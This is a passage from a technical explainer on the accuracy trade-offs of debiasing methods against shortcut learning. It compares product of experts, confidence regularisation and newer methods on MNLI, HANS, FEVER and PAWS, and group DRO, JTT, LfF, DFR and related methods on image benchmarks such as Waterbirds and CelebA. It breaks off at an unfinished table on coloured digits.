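For example, in MNLI, "Sweeney, we are flying low" entails "We are flying low to the ground". Suppose the cue-only model gives entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the half-trained main model gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The normalized product gives entailment a probability of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.03 + 0.02), or about 0.89. The combined prediction is already nearly right, so the main model has little left to correct.

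The table shows how strongly one training step pushes up the main model's score for the correct label. This push is the target probability minus the current one. In the first three rows the target is 1, so the push is 1 minus whichever probability the method trains. The conflicting pair is "The actor was paid by the judge" and "The actor paid the judge". Its correct label is neutral, and it uses the same invented probabilities. The teacher gives the correct label 0.9 in both cases.

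| Training | Aligned pair | Conflicting pair |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Product of experts | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Learned-mixin, *g* = 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Confidence regularisation | −0.03 | 0.57 |

Product of experts reduces the training signal from the aligned pair by more than three-quarters and increases it from the conflicting pair. Confidence regularisation lowers the target probability of entailment for the aligned pair from 0.90 to 0.47, so a main model that assigns 0.50 is slightly too confident. But entailment is still the most probable label in the target, because raising probabilities to a positive power doesn't change their order. The main model therefore learns to prefer the teacher's answer on every example.

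### Results on MNLI and FEVER

Utama and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT, five times with each method. Besides MNLI, they used FEVER, in which a classifier decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. The cue in FEVER is the claim's wording, which is often enough to predict the label without the evidence. The matching biased test, FEVER-Symmetric, has two versions and consists of handmade claim–evidence pairs in which the claim's wording doesn't help predict the label. All figures are percentages.

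| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric, v1 | Symmetric, v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.6 | 61.1 | 85.8 | 57.9 | 64.4 |
| Product of experts | 83.0 | 69.2 | 83.3 | 61.7 | 65.5 |
| Learned-mixin | slightly lower | 64.9 | 83.1 | 60.4 | 64.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.7 | 69.1 | 86.4 | 60.5 | 66.2 |

On HANS, a balanced set in which every pair has full word overlap, product of experts and confidence regularisation both gained about 8 points. The standard deviation between runs was 2.6 points for the first and 1.2 for the second, so the gains are well beyond chance, but the 0.1-point difference between the methods is within the noise. Product of experts lost 1.6 points on MNLI and 2.5 on FEVER, while confidence regularisation lost nothing on either.

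The 1.6 points come from a single run per method because submissions to MNLI's hidden test set were limited. Utama and colleagues submitted the run with the median biased-test accuracy. The loss on FEVER is an average over all five runs.

Confidence regularisation did less well against a different cue in MNLI, the wording of the second sentence, which often contains clues to the label even without the first. The biased test is MNLI-hard, the test pairs that a classifier can't get right from the second sentence alone. Product of experts raised accuracy on it from 76.8% to 79.8% and lost 1.8 points on the ordinary test. Confidence regularisation reached only 78.3% and lost 0.5 points. Learned-mixin reached 79.2% but lost 5.1 points. Utama and colleagues had no development set for the biased tests on which to tune its penalty weight *w*, so they used a default value, which may explain the larger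 loss.

Only part of confidence regularisation's 8-point gain on HANS comes from information about the cue. When the second network copied the teacher with no change to the teacher's confidence, HANS accuracy still rose by 3.3 points, from 61.1% to 64.4%.

### Where the lost accuracy comes from

Utama and colleagues traced the drop in MNLI accuracy largely to the examples that can be solved from the cue alone. Product of experts reduces these examples' contribution to training so much that it effectively shrinks the training set. When they added the cue-only model's predictions back at test time, MNLI accuracy returned to BERT's original level, but performance on HANS fell back to its original poor level.

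The two-signal example shows why both return at the same time. Adding 2.94*b* to the debiased score 1.73*t* recreates the original predictor, which always follows the cue.

But this experiment doesn't show whether the main model had only stopped using the cue or had also become worse at the task. The cue-only model is good at the examples that the main model learned less from, so adding it back would hide undertraining too. Testing on examples without the cue could separate the two explanations. On Ravichander and colleagues' cue-free examples, reweighting lowered BERT's accuracy by 0 to 2.9 points, so undertraining can happen but is not always large.

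Some of the loss may come from a badly calibrated cue-only model, one whose confidence doesn't match how often it is right. For two equally common labels, Xiong and colleagues prove that debiasing changes the best prediction for ordinary data exactly when the cue-only model gives that label a higher probability than the full input justifies. Suppose the full input makes entailment 85% likely. If the cue-only model gives entailment a probability of 90%, the main model should learn scores proportional to 0.85/0.90 for entailment and 0.15/0.10 for non-entailment, so it predicts non-entailment. If the cue-only model gives 80%, the scores are proportional to 0.85/0.80 and 0.15/0.20, and the prediction remains entailment.

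Xiong and colleagues found that the usual cue-only models for MNLI and FEVER are poorly calibrated, and that calibrating them improved accuracy on the biased tests. But calibration can't remove the whole loss in clean accuracy. In the two-signal example, the cue's label is 77% likely when the signals disagree, but even a perfectly calibrated cue-only model gives it a probability of 95%. The debiased model therefore reverses its prediction whenever the signals disagree, and loses the full 10 points.

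### Paraphrases, and the question of a moved threshold

The trade-off is much harsher in paraphrase detection. In Quora Question Pairs (QQP), the task is to say whether two questions are duplicates, and word overlap again predicts the label. The biased test, PAWS, contains pairs that share almost all their words but mostly differ in meaning, often because the words are in a different order. Duplicates in PAWS are therefore the aligned examples, and non-duplicates are the conflicting ones.

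The first four columns below give the percent accuracies that Utama and colleagues report. The last two give a measure of separation calculated from those accuracies.

| Training | QQP, duplicates | QQP, non-duplicates | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates | Separation, QQP | Separation, PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 | 2.63 | 0.57 |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5 | 91.9 | 69.7 | 51.7 | 2.15 | 0.56 |
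| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 | 2.38 | 0.55 |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 | 2.41 | 0.49 |

Learned-mixin raised accuracy on PAWS non-duplicates by 42 points but lowered it on duplicates by 27. A model can produce that pattern by predicting "duplicate" less often, without understanding the questions any better.

To check this, suppose that the model computes one number for each pair and answers "duplicate" if the number is above a threshold. If the numbers are normally distributed with the same spread for both labels, the distance between the two averages, measured in units of that spread, is

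$$d = \Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on duplicates}) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on non-duplicates}),$$

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the probit function from the previous section. Moving the threshold raises one term and lowers the other by the same amount, so *d* changes only if the model gets better or worse at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

On PAWS, *d* is 0.57 before debiasing and between 0.49 and 0.56 afterwards, so none of the methods made BERT better at telling reordered questions from real paraphrases. Learned-mixin still raised the mean of the two PAWS accuracies from 53.4% to 60.7%. Even an average that weights both labels equally can therefore improve when the model is no better at telling them apart.

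On PAWS, reducing BERT's reliance on overlap has the same effect as raising the threshold. Nearly every pair has high overlap, so a model that relies on overlap adds about the same amount to every score, and removing that amount lowers all the scores together. Results that look like a moved threshold therefore don't show that the methods left BERT's reliance on overlap unchanged.

The QQP results help distinguish a shift in threshold from reduced reliance on overlap, because overlap varies in that dataset. If learned-mixin had only moved the threshold, *d* would have stayed at 2.63, and as accuracy on duplicates fell to 77.5%, accuracy on non-duplicates would have risen to about 97%. It was 91.9%. The debiased model had therefore lost information that helped it on QQP, as expected if it used overlap less. Most plausibly, BERT relied less on overlap and learned nothing to replace it. This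 calculation assumes normally distributed scores and uses averages over runs, so small differences in *d* are not meaningful.

Overall PAWS accuracy is even easier to misread. Standard BERT usually gets 33% to 34% of all PAWS pairs right. Together with the accuracies above, this implies that about 28% of the pairs are duplicates, so a program that always answered "not a duplicate" would score about 72%, well above every model in the table.

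Confidence regularisation helped little on PAWS because QQP has few training examples without the cue. The cue-only model correctly classified almost 80% of QQP's training pairs, and it gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 in 53% of them, compared with 12% in MNLI. For most of QQP, the softened targets were therefore spread almost evenly across the labels, and the network learned little from them.

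Adding 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training data worked better. Confidence regularisation then reached 77.1% on the remaining PAWS pairs. Standard training reached 71.6%, about what the constant answer would get. Product of experts reached 93% on non-duplicates, but with a large loss of accuracy on duplicates.

### Has the cost shrunk since 2020?

A method from 2025 avoids specifying the cue in advance. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, short for Divergence-Based Regularization, first train BERT in the standard way and find the three words in each example that most influence its prediction. A small classifier then tries to predict the label from those three words alone. The more confident it is, the more likely the method is to mask the words when it trains the final model. The loss is

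$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\text{JSD}(p_{\text{original}},\, p_{\text{masked}}),$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the predictions for the original and masked texts differ. The second term penalises a model whose answer changes when the three words disappear. For the Sweeney pair, the standard model attended mostly to the name and chose a wrong label with a probability of 0.39. The debiased model spread its attention over more words and chose the right one with 0.68.

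Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84.5%, while accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 68.6%. On FEVER, ordinary accuracy rose from 85.6% to 86.4%, and accuracy on the two Symmetric sets rose by 4.1 and 3.3 points. Each Symmetric set has only 712 examples, so each accuracy measured on them has a sampling error of nearly 2 points. Accuracy on QQP fell from 91.0% to 90.7%, while accuracy on PAWS rose from 33.5% to 41.8%, still far below the 72% a model would get by always giving the same answer.

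It is doubtful that the three words Li and colleagues present as shortcuts really are shortcuts. Their small classifier got 97% of MNLI examples right from those words, far more than BERT gets on the whole text of new examples. But the examples came from MNLI's training data, and the method had used the correct labels to pick the words, so the selection probably revealed much about the label. The comparison with older methods is also weak, because several of the scores for those methods come from earlier papers rather than new runs.

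Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, provide a better comparison, with all methods on BERT-base and five seeds each. Their own method, InterpoLL, treats training examples that a very small language model gets wrong as conflicting. It then blends the representation of each aligned example with that of a conflicting example with the same label:

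$$z_i = (1-\lambda)\,f(x_i) + \lambda\,f(x_j), \qquad \lambda \sim \text{Uniform}(0,\,0.5).$$

The aligned example keeps more than half of its own representation, so it still contributes to training, but its cue is weaker. InterpoLL lost 0.3 points on MNLI and raised HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 75.6%. It lost 0.6 points on FEVER and gained 12.8 on the Symmetric test. On QQP it lost 0.4 points, and it raised PAWS accuracy from 33.8% to 56.9%.

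Two comparisons date from 2026. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT with product of experts, using a cue-only model built from text patterns that their own system had found. Alavi's *Peel, Don't Whack* used handmade overlap features, as in 2020, and also tested training on rewritten examples. A language model rewrote MNLI pairs to change their style, length, overlap or negation but not their labels, and a second model checked the result. The table shows the change from standard training in percentage points, with BERT-base in every case.

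| Source | Method | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utama and colleagues, 2020 | Product of experts | −1.6 | +8.1 |
| | Confidence regularisation | +0.1 | +8.0 |
| Korakakis and colleagues, 2025 | Product of experts | −1.1 | +7.3 |
| | Confidence regularisation | −0.2 | +9.5 |
| | InterpoLL | −0.3 | +13.2 |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | DBR | 0.0 | +6.2 |
| Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026 | Product of experts | −1.2 at most | +11.4 |
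| Alavi, 2026 | Product of experts | −1.3 | +10.8 |
| | Rewritten examples | −0.1 | +5.7 |

Product of experts still lowers clean accuracy by about as much as it did in 2020. Newer methods lower it less, but confidence regularisation already caused no loss on MNLI in 2020, so the clearest progress is InterpoLL's larger gain with a similarly small loss. No other group in the table has repeated that result. Standard BERT's HANS accuracy ranges from 52.4% to 62.4% across studies, so changes within one study are more informative than scores from different studies.

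Methods that have to find the cue themselves are less dependable. In one version of product of experts, a weak model trained on the whole text replaces the handmade cue-only model. With this version, Korakakis and colleagues measured a gain of 9.4 points on HANS and a loss of 1.1 on MNLI, while Alavi measured a gain of 0.8 and a loss of 2.1.

Alavi's results may also reflect a shift in threshold. With product of experts, accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS rose from 20.0% to 58.5%, but the overall scores imply that accuracy on the entailment half fell from 98% to about 81%. Separation, measured as for PAWS, fell from 1.21 to 1.10, so BERT again answered "entailment" less often without getting better at recognising it.

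A better pretrained model improved both accuracies. With standard training, Alavi got 90.2% on MNLI and 77.3% on HANS from DeBERTa-v3-base, a newer language model. BERT with product of experts got 83.3% and 69.8%. DeBERTa correctly classified nearly every entailment pair in HANS and 54.8% of the non-entailment pairs, so its advantage over standard BERT comes from being better at telling the two apart. Training it further on rewritten examples added 2 points on HANS without lowering MNLI accuracy.

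## The trade-off in image classifiers

Debiasing methods for image classifiers mostly work by giving the few conflicting training pictures more influence. They differ in how they choose those pictures and whether someone must first label the cue in every picture.

### Reweighting and subsampling

The simplest approach gives every group the same total influence. If there are *m* groups and group *g* has *n<sub>g</sub>* training pictures, *group reweighting* minimises

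$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{g=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

In Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land then has about 62 times the weight of each of the 3,498 landbirds on land. *Subsampling* achieves the same balance by discarding pictures until every group is the size of the smallest. That leaves 224 of the 4,795 pictures in Waterbirds, and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA.

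Both methods require knowing the cue in every training picture. A weaker version balances only the labels, for instance by giving waterbirds and landbirds equal weight, and needs no information about the cue.

Reweighting and subsampling can produce different networks. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, note that if a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, long training gives the same boundary for any positive example weights. Removing examples can move the boundary. Large networks seem to behave similarly, since reweighting worked best in the paper's experiments when training stopped early. The best reweighted Waterbirds models trained for three passes over the data. With balanced random sampling, three passes use each waterbird on land about 64 times and leave out about a third of the landbirds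 on land, so early stopping makes reweighting resemble subsampling.

### Group DRO

Reweighting fixes the weights in advance. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts them during training, depending on which groups the network currently finds hard. Its objective is the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

Training on only the worst group at each step would be unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight *q<sub>g</sub>* for every group. It multiplies each weight by exp(*ηℓ<sub>g</sub>*), where *ℓ<sub>g</sub>* is the group's loss, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose *η* is 0.1 and two groups start with equal weights. If their losses stay at 2.0 and 0.1, the first group has 6.7 times the weight of the second after ten updates. Like reweighting, group DRO needs a cue label for every training picture.

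Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO with the usual training settings did not improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA, which stayed at 41.1%. The network had fitted every training picture, including those of blond men, so the loss was close to zero in all groups and group DRO had no high-loss group to prioritize.

The remedy was to keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by stopping training early or by penalising large parameters more heavily. With a penalty 1,000 times the default, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on CelebA. The penalty alone didn't help; standard training with it reached only 37.8%.

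Accuracy also drops more between training and test data for small groups. In Waterbirds, even with a strong penalty, it fell 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding *C*/√*n<sub>g</sub>* to each group's loss, where *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of training examples in the group and *C* is a constant chosen by tuning. In Waterbirds, the added term is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest, so training puts more weight on small groups than it would based on their training loss alone.

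### Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure

Labelling the cue in every training picture is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a network's early mistakes instead. Their method, JTT, has three steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way, but only for a limited number of passes.
2. Collect the training pictures that it misclassifies. Call this the error set *E*.
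3. Train a new network that counts each picture in *E* as λ pictures.

The second network minimises

$$\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)) + \sum_{i\notin E}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

The method relies on the first network learning the cue before the task, so that its mistakes are mostly conflicting pictures. This was only partly true on Waterbirds. The error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but the figures Liu and colleagues give for each group imply that more than half of the set was waterbirds on *water*, which are aligned. They suspect the first network got these wrong because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the training data.

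Removing those aligned pictures from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. When Liu and colleagues instead replaced every picture in the error set with a random one from the same group, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The benefit therefore depends on how many pictures of each group are in the error set, not which ones. This suggests that JTT works as a rough form of group reweighting that also balances the labels.

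Learning from Failure (LfF), the method that Nam and colleagues propose in the paper of that name, trains two networks side by side. The first is a helper that is meant to rely on the cue. If *p* is the probability it gives to the correct label, its loss is

$$\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},$$

where *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the usual gradient multiplied by *p<sup>q</sup>*. With *q* = 0.7, the multiplier is 0.93 for a picture with *p* = 0.9 and 0.20 for one with *p* = 0.1. The helper therefore learns mostly from pictures it already gets right, which strengthens its reliance on whatever was easy to learn first.

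The second network is the one that people will use. It weights each training picture by

$$W = \frac{\log p_B}{\log p_B + \log p_D},$$

where *p<sub>B</sub>* and *p<sub>D</sub>* are the probabilities that the helper and the second network give to the correct label. For an aligned picture with *p<sub>B</sub>* = 0.95 and *p<sub>D</sub>* = 0.6, the weight is 0.09. For a conflicting picture with *p<sub>B</sub>* = 0.05 and *p<sub>D</sub>* = 0.4, it is 0.77.

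Neither method uses cue labels during training, although Liu and colleagues used them in the validation data to tune both.

### Retraining the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), from Kirichenko and colleagues, retrains only the last layer of an already trained network, using a small set of images with equal-sized groups. It needs cue labels just for this set.

As Delzer and Bender explain, DFR assumes that the network has already learned to detect the task feature during standard training, and that the only problem is that the last layer gives the cue too much weight. In the earlier example, the last layer's score was *w<sub>t</sub>t* + *w<sub>b</sub>b*, where *t* is the task signal and *b* is the cue signal. In a balanced set, *b* carries no information about the label, so retraining should push *w<sub>b</sub>* towards zero. DFR can't help if the network never learned to compute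 *t*.

The last layer should preferably be retrained on images that the network was not trained on before. If the network has already memorised the images, the loss starts close to zero and the last layer has almost nothing to learn from.

### How much accuracy each method costs

Liu and colleagues tuned JTT, LfF, group DRO and standard training all by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives each method's test accuracy as a percentage. The "ratio" columns show how many points of worst-group accuracy each method gained per point of average accuracy it lost, both relative to standard training.

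| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Ratio | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3 | 72.6 | – | 95.6 | 47.2 | – |
| LfF | 91.2 | 78.0 | 0.9 | 85.1 | 77.2 | 2.9 |
| JTT | 93.3 | 86.7 | 3.5 | 88.0 | 81.1 | 4.5 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 | 4.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 | 15.4 |

Group DRO gained the most and lost the least on CelebA. On Waterbirds, it was close to JTT only in average accuracy. Group DRO was also given the cue label of every training picture. Only LfF on Waterbirds lost more than it gained. When the loss is small, a small change in it changes the ratio of gain to loss considerably. If group DRO's loss on CelebA were half a point larger or smaller, its ratio would be 13 or 19, respectively.

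The ratio also depends heavily on the mix of groups in the test set. If a method changes accuracy in group *g* by Δ<sub>g</sub>, and that group makes up a share π<sub>g</sub> of the test set, then

$$\text{change in average} = \sum_g \pi_g\,\Delta_g.$$

The loss in average accuracy depends on each group's share of the pictures, but the gain in the worst group does not. In the Waterbirds training mix, 73% of the pictures are landbirds on land and 1.2% are waterbirds on land, the worst group. Group DRO's gain of 18.8 points in that group therefore adds only about 0.2 points to an average weighted by this mix, while losing one point on landbirds on land would subtract 0.7.

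The averages in the table weight each group by its share of the training data. Standard training on Waterbirds has group accuracies of 99.3%, 96.3%, 73.3% and 72.6%, which average 97.3% with those weights but 85.4% with equal weights. With equal weights, group DRO's average would be at least its worst-group accuracy of 91.4%, so it would beat standard training by at least 6 points, and there would be no drop in average accuracy to divide by. The same is true on CelebA, where the equally weighted average is 82.7% for standard training and at least 88.9% for group DRO.

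Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested many of these methods under one protocol and found no drop in average accuracy on Waterbirds. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 78.6% and average accuracy from 84.1% to 88.8%. This is probably because they averaged over the test pictures without reweighting them, and half of those pictures are conflicting.

The choice of baseline also matters. With a strong penalty on large parameters, Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO model reached 96.6% average accuracy and 84.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Compared with their default standard model (97.3% and 60.0%), it gained 35 points of worst-group accuracy for each point of average accuracy lost. Compared with standard training under the same strong penalty (95.7% and 21.3%), it lost no average accuracy. When they stopped group DRO early instead, it reached 93.2%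 and 86.0%, a gain of only 6 points for each point lost relative to the default model. Ratios from different studies are therefore comparable only if the test mix, baseline and training settings all match.

Average accuracy can also hide a drop in precision, the share of a model's predictions of a label that are correct. Yang and colleagues report a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision. For example, suppose a model recognises 89% of blond men but also calls 5% of other men blond. With the group sizes in CelebA's training set, it would find about 1,230 blond men and wrongly call about 3,340 others blond. Only 27% of the men it called blond would be blond, even though its accuracy would be at least 89% on both groups.

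### How close simple balancing comes

Idrissi and colleagues tested 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset and ran each combination five times. They report worst-group accuracy in percent. Besides the two image datasets, they used MultiNLI, where the cue is negation words, and CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the cue is the mention of a demographic group.

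| Training | Cue labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| JTT | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Label reweighting | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
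| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

On average, subsampling came within 1.7 points of group DRO, and each pass over the data took about an eighth of the time. The gap comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averaged about 0.9 points better, though differences of that size are within the variation between runs.

A method's reported gain can depend heavily on the baseline, as a comparison with Liu and colleagues' results shows. On Waterbirds, JTT scored about the same in both studies, 86.7% in theirs and 85.6% in this one. But standard training scored 72.6% in theirs and 85.5% in this one, so JTT's gain shrank from 14.1 points to 0.1. On CelebA, a gain of 33.9 points became a loss of 4.1, although JTT's result there varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points. Better-tuned standard training probably explains much of the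 change.

Label reweighting is also the fairest comparison for JTT, since neither uses cue labels in training. It beat JTT by 2.1 points on average, which fits the finding that JTT's error set partly balanced the labels. A complex method should therefore have to beat well-tuned standard training and simple balancing, given the same information, before anyone credits its gain to its added complexity.

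Idrissi and colleagues report no average accuracies, so their results don't show whether, or by how much, balancing lowers average accuracy when it discards more than 95% of the training pictures. Subsampling's success with so few pictures may also be due more to the benchmarks than to the method. The image networks had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, and Idrissi and colleagues themselves ask whether the tasks are too easy.

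MultiNLI is the clear exception. Only about 7% of its training pairs contain one of the negation words, so the cue can help with only a small part of the data. But subsampling to balance the six groups leaves only 9,126 of 206,175 pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that losing this data cancels out the benefit of removing such a limited cue, and that group DRO does better because it adjusts its weights more flexibly.

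### ShortcutProbe, and the same extra data for each method

Methods that retrain the last layer usually get extra images, which makes it hard to tell whether the method or the data helped. In their comparison, Zheng and colleagues let every correction method train on the same half of the validation data and used the other half for tuning. No method had cue labels.

The ShortcutProbe method first looks for features that different labels share. For each label, it collects pictures that the network gives that label, both correctly and wrongly. For example, if the network calls some landbirds waterbirds, those pictures may have water in common with the pictures of real waterbirds. The method then learns a small set of directions in the network's representation. It chooses them so that the last layer still predicts "waterbird" for both kinds of picture when it sees only the part of the representation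 along those directions.

ShortcutProbe then retrains the last layer to minimise a constant times

$$\frac{\text{loss on the full representations}}{\text{loss on the shortcut parts alone}}.$$

The ratio is small if the last layer is right when it sees everything and wrong when it sees only the suspected shortcut.

The table shows average and worst-group accuracy in percent. CheXpert is the chest X-ray dataset. Its labels here are "finding" and "no finding", and its groups also depend on the patient's race and sex. DFR normally balances groups, but without cue labels it had to use the class labels instead.

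| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.3 / 80.3 | 95.2 / 45.6 | 90.8 / 22.0 |
| JTT | 93.3 / 86.7 | 88.6 / 40.6 | 75.2 / 60.4 |
| DFR with class labels | 95.0 / 90.3 | 92.9 / 72.2 | 78.7 / 72.7 |
| ShortcutProbe | 95.0 / 90.8 | 91.4 / 83.4 | 79.0 / 75.0 |

On Waterbirds, DFR and ShortcutProbe raised both accuracies, probably in large part because they used extra data that standard training didn't. The Waterbirds validation images are balanced, so retraining the last layer on them breaks the link between cue and label, whether or not the method uses cue labels.

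CelebA is a better test of whether a method can find a shortcut without labels. On this dataset, ShortcutProbe's worst-group accuracy was 11.2 points higher than DFR's, but it lost 1.5 more points of average accuracy. DFR still had the better ratio, gaining 11.6 points of worst-group accuracy for each point of average accuracy lost, compared with 9.9 for ShortcutProbe. The ratio favours modest improvements that lose little average accuracy, so it can't replace comparing both accuracies.

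Some of ShortcutProbe's gain may not depend on finding real shortcuts. On CheXpert, Zheng and colleagues found that random directions gave better worst-group accuracy than no directions, though not as good as the learned ones.

Zheng and colleagues may have copied JTT's worst-group figures for Waterbirds and CelebA from Liu and colleagues' paper instead of running JTT on the shared data. Both figures are identical to ones in that paper, and the 40.6% comes from a version of JTT that Liu and colleagues had tuned for *average* accuracy.

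DFR and ShortcutProbe each lower average accuracy on CheXpert by about 12 points, by far the largest drop among the datasets. Yang and colleagues classify CheXpert as having unequal numbers of each label and each patient group, but no spurious correlation. A network can get a high average on such data by predicting the common label too often. The large gain in worst-group accuracy may therefore come mostly from predicting the rarer label more often, rather than from reduced reliance on a shortcut.

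### When there are only eight conflicting pictures

Waterbirds has 240 conflicting training pictures, and CelebA has 1,387 blond men. Delzer and Bender tested correction methods with far fewer such pictures. Most of their experiments used 800 training pictures, with eight in each of the rarest groups. In the "symmetric" versions of their datasets, the cue matched the label in 98% of pictures. They trained one network per dataset from scratch and then applied every correction method to that network. This included group DRO, which normally replaces standard training from the start.

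The tests also covered methods that build on tools for explaining a network's decisions. RR-ClArC finds the direction in the network's representation that corresponds to the cue, and penalises the network for being sensitive to it. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) edits each picture until the network's prediction changes. A "teacher" then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the edit must have changed something irrelevant, so the method adds the edited picture to the training data with its original label.

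The table shows mean-group and worst-group accuracy in percent. In "Squares", a set of artificial pictures, the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the cue is the brightness of the background. In "Smiling", the cue is how opaque a watermark is. In Camelyon17, it is the colouring of the tissue images, which differs between two hospitals. In "Follicles", a set of microscope images, the cue is the follicle's size. This dataset is larger, with 93 training pictures in its smallest group. The last row also includes four less skewed versions of the other datasets, and its figures are simple means over all nine experiments.

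| Data | Standard | DFR | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| CelebA, smiling | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| CelebA, blond | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
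| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean of all nine | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

DFR and group DRO were much weaker here than on the usual benchmarks. DFR raised mean-group accuracy by only about 4 points on average, and by less than half a point on the blond-hair task. Delzer and Bender had no extra pictures for retraining, so they retrained the last layer on pictures the network had already seen. In most cases the network already classified all 32 retraining pictures correctly, so DFR had almost nothing to correct. On Follicles, where the network started with 81.6% accuracy on the retraining pictures, DFR gained 10.2 points.

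CFKD's lead is less clear than it looks in the table. Its teacher was a network trained on data with equal-sized groups, which gave CFKD information the other methods lacked. Delzer and Bender justify this by saying the teacher stands in for a human expert who can label pictures correctly. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors. CFKD also didn't work on the less skewed version of Camelyon17, where it left mean-group accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. DFR did best there, with a mean of 81.8%.

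Since these are group means, they don't show how much accuracy each method would lose on data with the same mix of groups as the training set. The rankings are also uncertain, because most of the validation sets used for tuning contained only two pictures from each of the rarest groups.

### Weak and rare cues

In Waterbirds, every picture has a background that strongly suggests a label. In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that cues in real data are usually weaker and affect fewer examples. They measure the strength of a cue separately from how many examples it affects.

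The *magnitude* of a cue value *a*, such as a water background, is how much the mix of labels among examples with that value differs from the mix in the whole dataset. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\rho_a = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{P(y\mid a)},$$

which is zero if the value says nothing about the label. The *prevalence* of the bias is the share of examples that have a cue value with a magnitude above some threshold.

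Idrissi and colleagues' group counts let us calculate magnitude and prevalence for two familiar datasets. In Waterbirds, the magnitude is about 0.43 for land backgrounds and 0.96 for water backgrounds. Both exceed a threshold of 0.1, so the prevalence is 100%. In MultiNLI, the magnitude is 0.41 if the second sentence contains a negation word but only 0.003 if it doesn't. Negation is about as informative as a land background, but the prevalence is only 7%. With the same threshold, Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 8% for the link between gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of photographs from the internet. They found a prevalence of 15% for the link between race and risk level in COMPAS, a dataset of predictions about whether offenders will commit another crime.

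Methods such as LfF use a helper network to detect the cue. The helper learns the cue when nearly every picture contains a strong one, but when most pictures contain no useful cue, it has to learn the real task from them. LfF then gives those pictures low weights because the helper already classifies them well. For instance, if the helper gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 and the main network gives it 0.8, the weight is only 0.04. The main network therefore learns little from the pictures most useful for learning the task.

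Kuang and colleagues tested this by changing how the colours matched the labels in a set of coloured handwritten digits. The table shows accuracy in percent on a balanced test set. The last column is for their own fix, explained below.

| Cue in the training data | Standard | LfF | LfF with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
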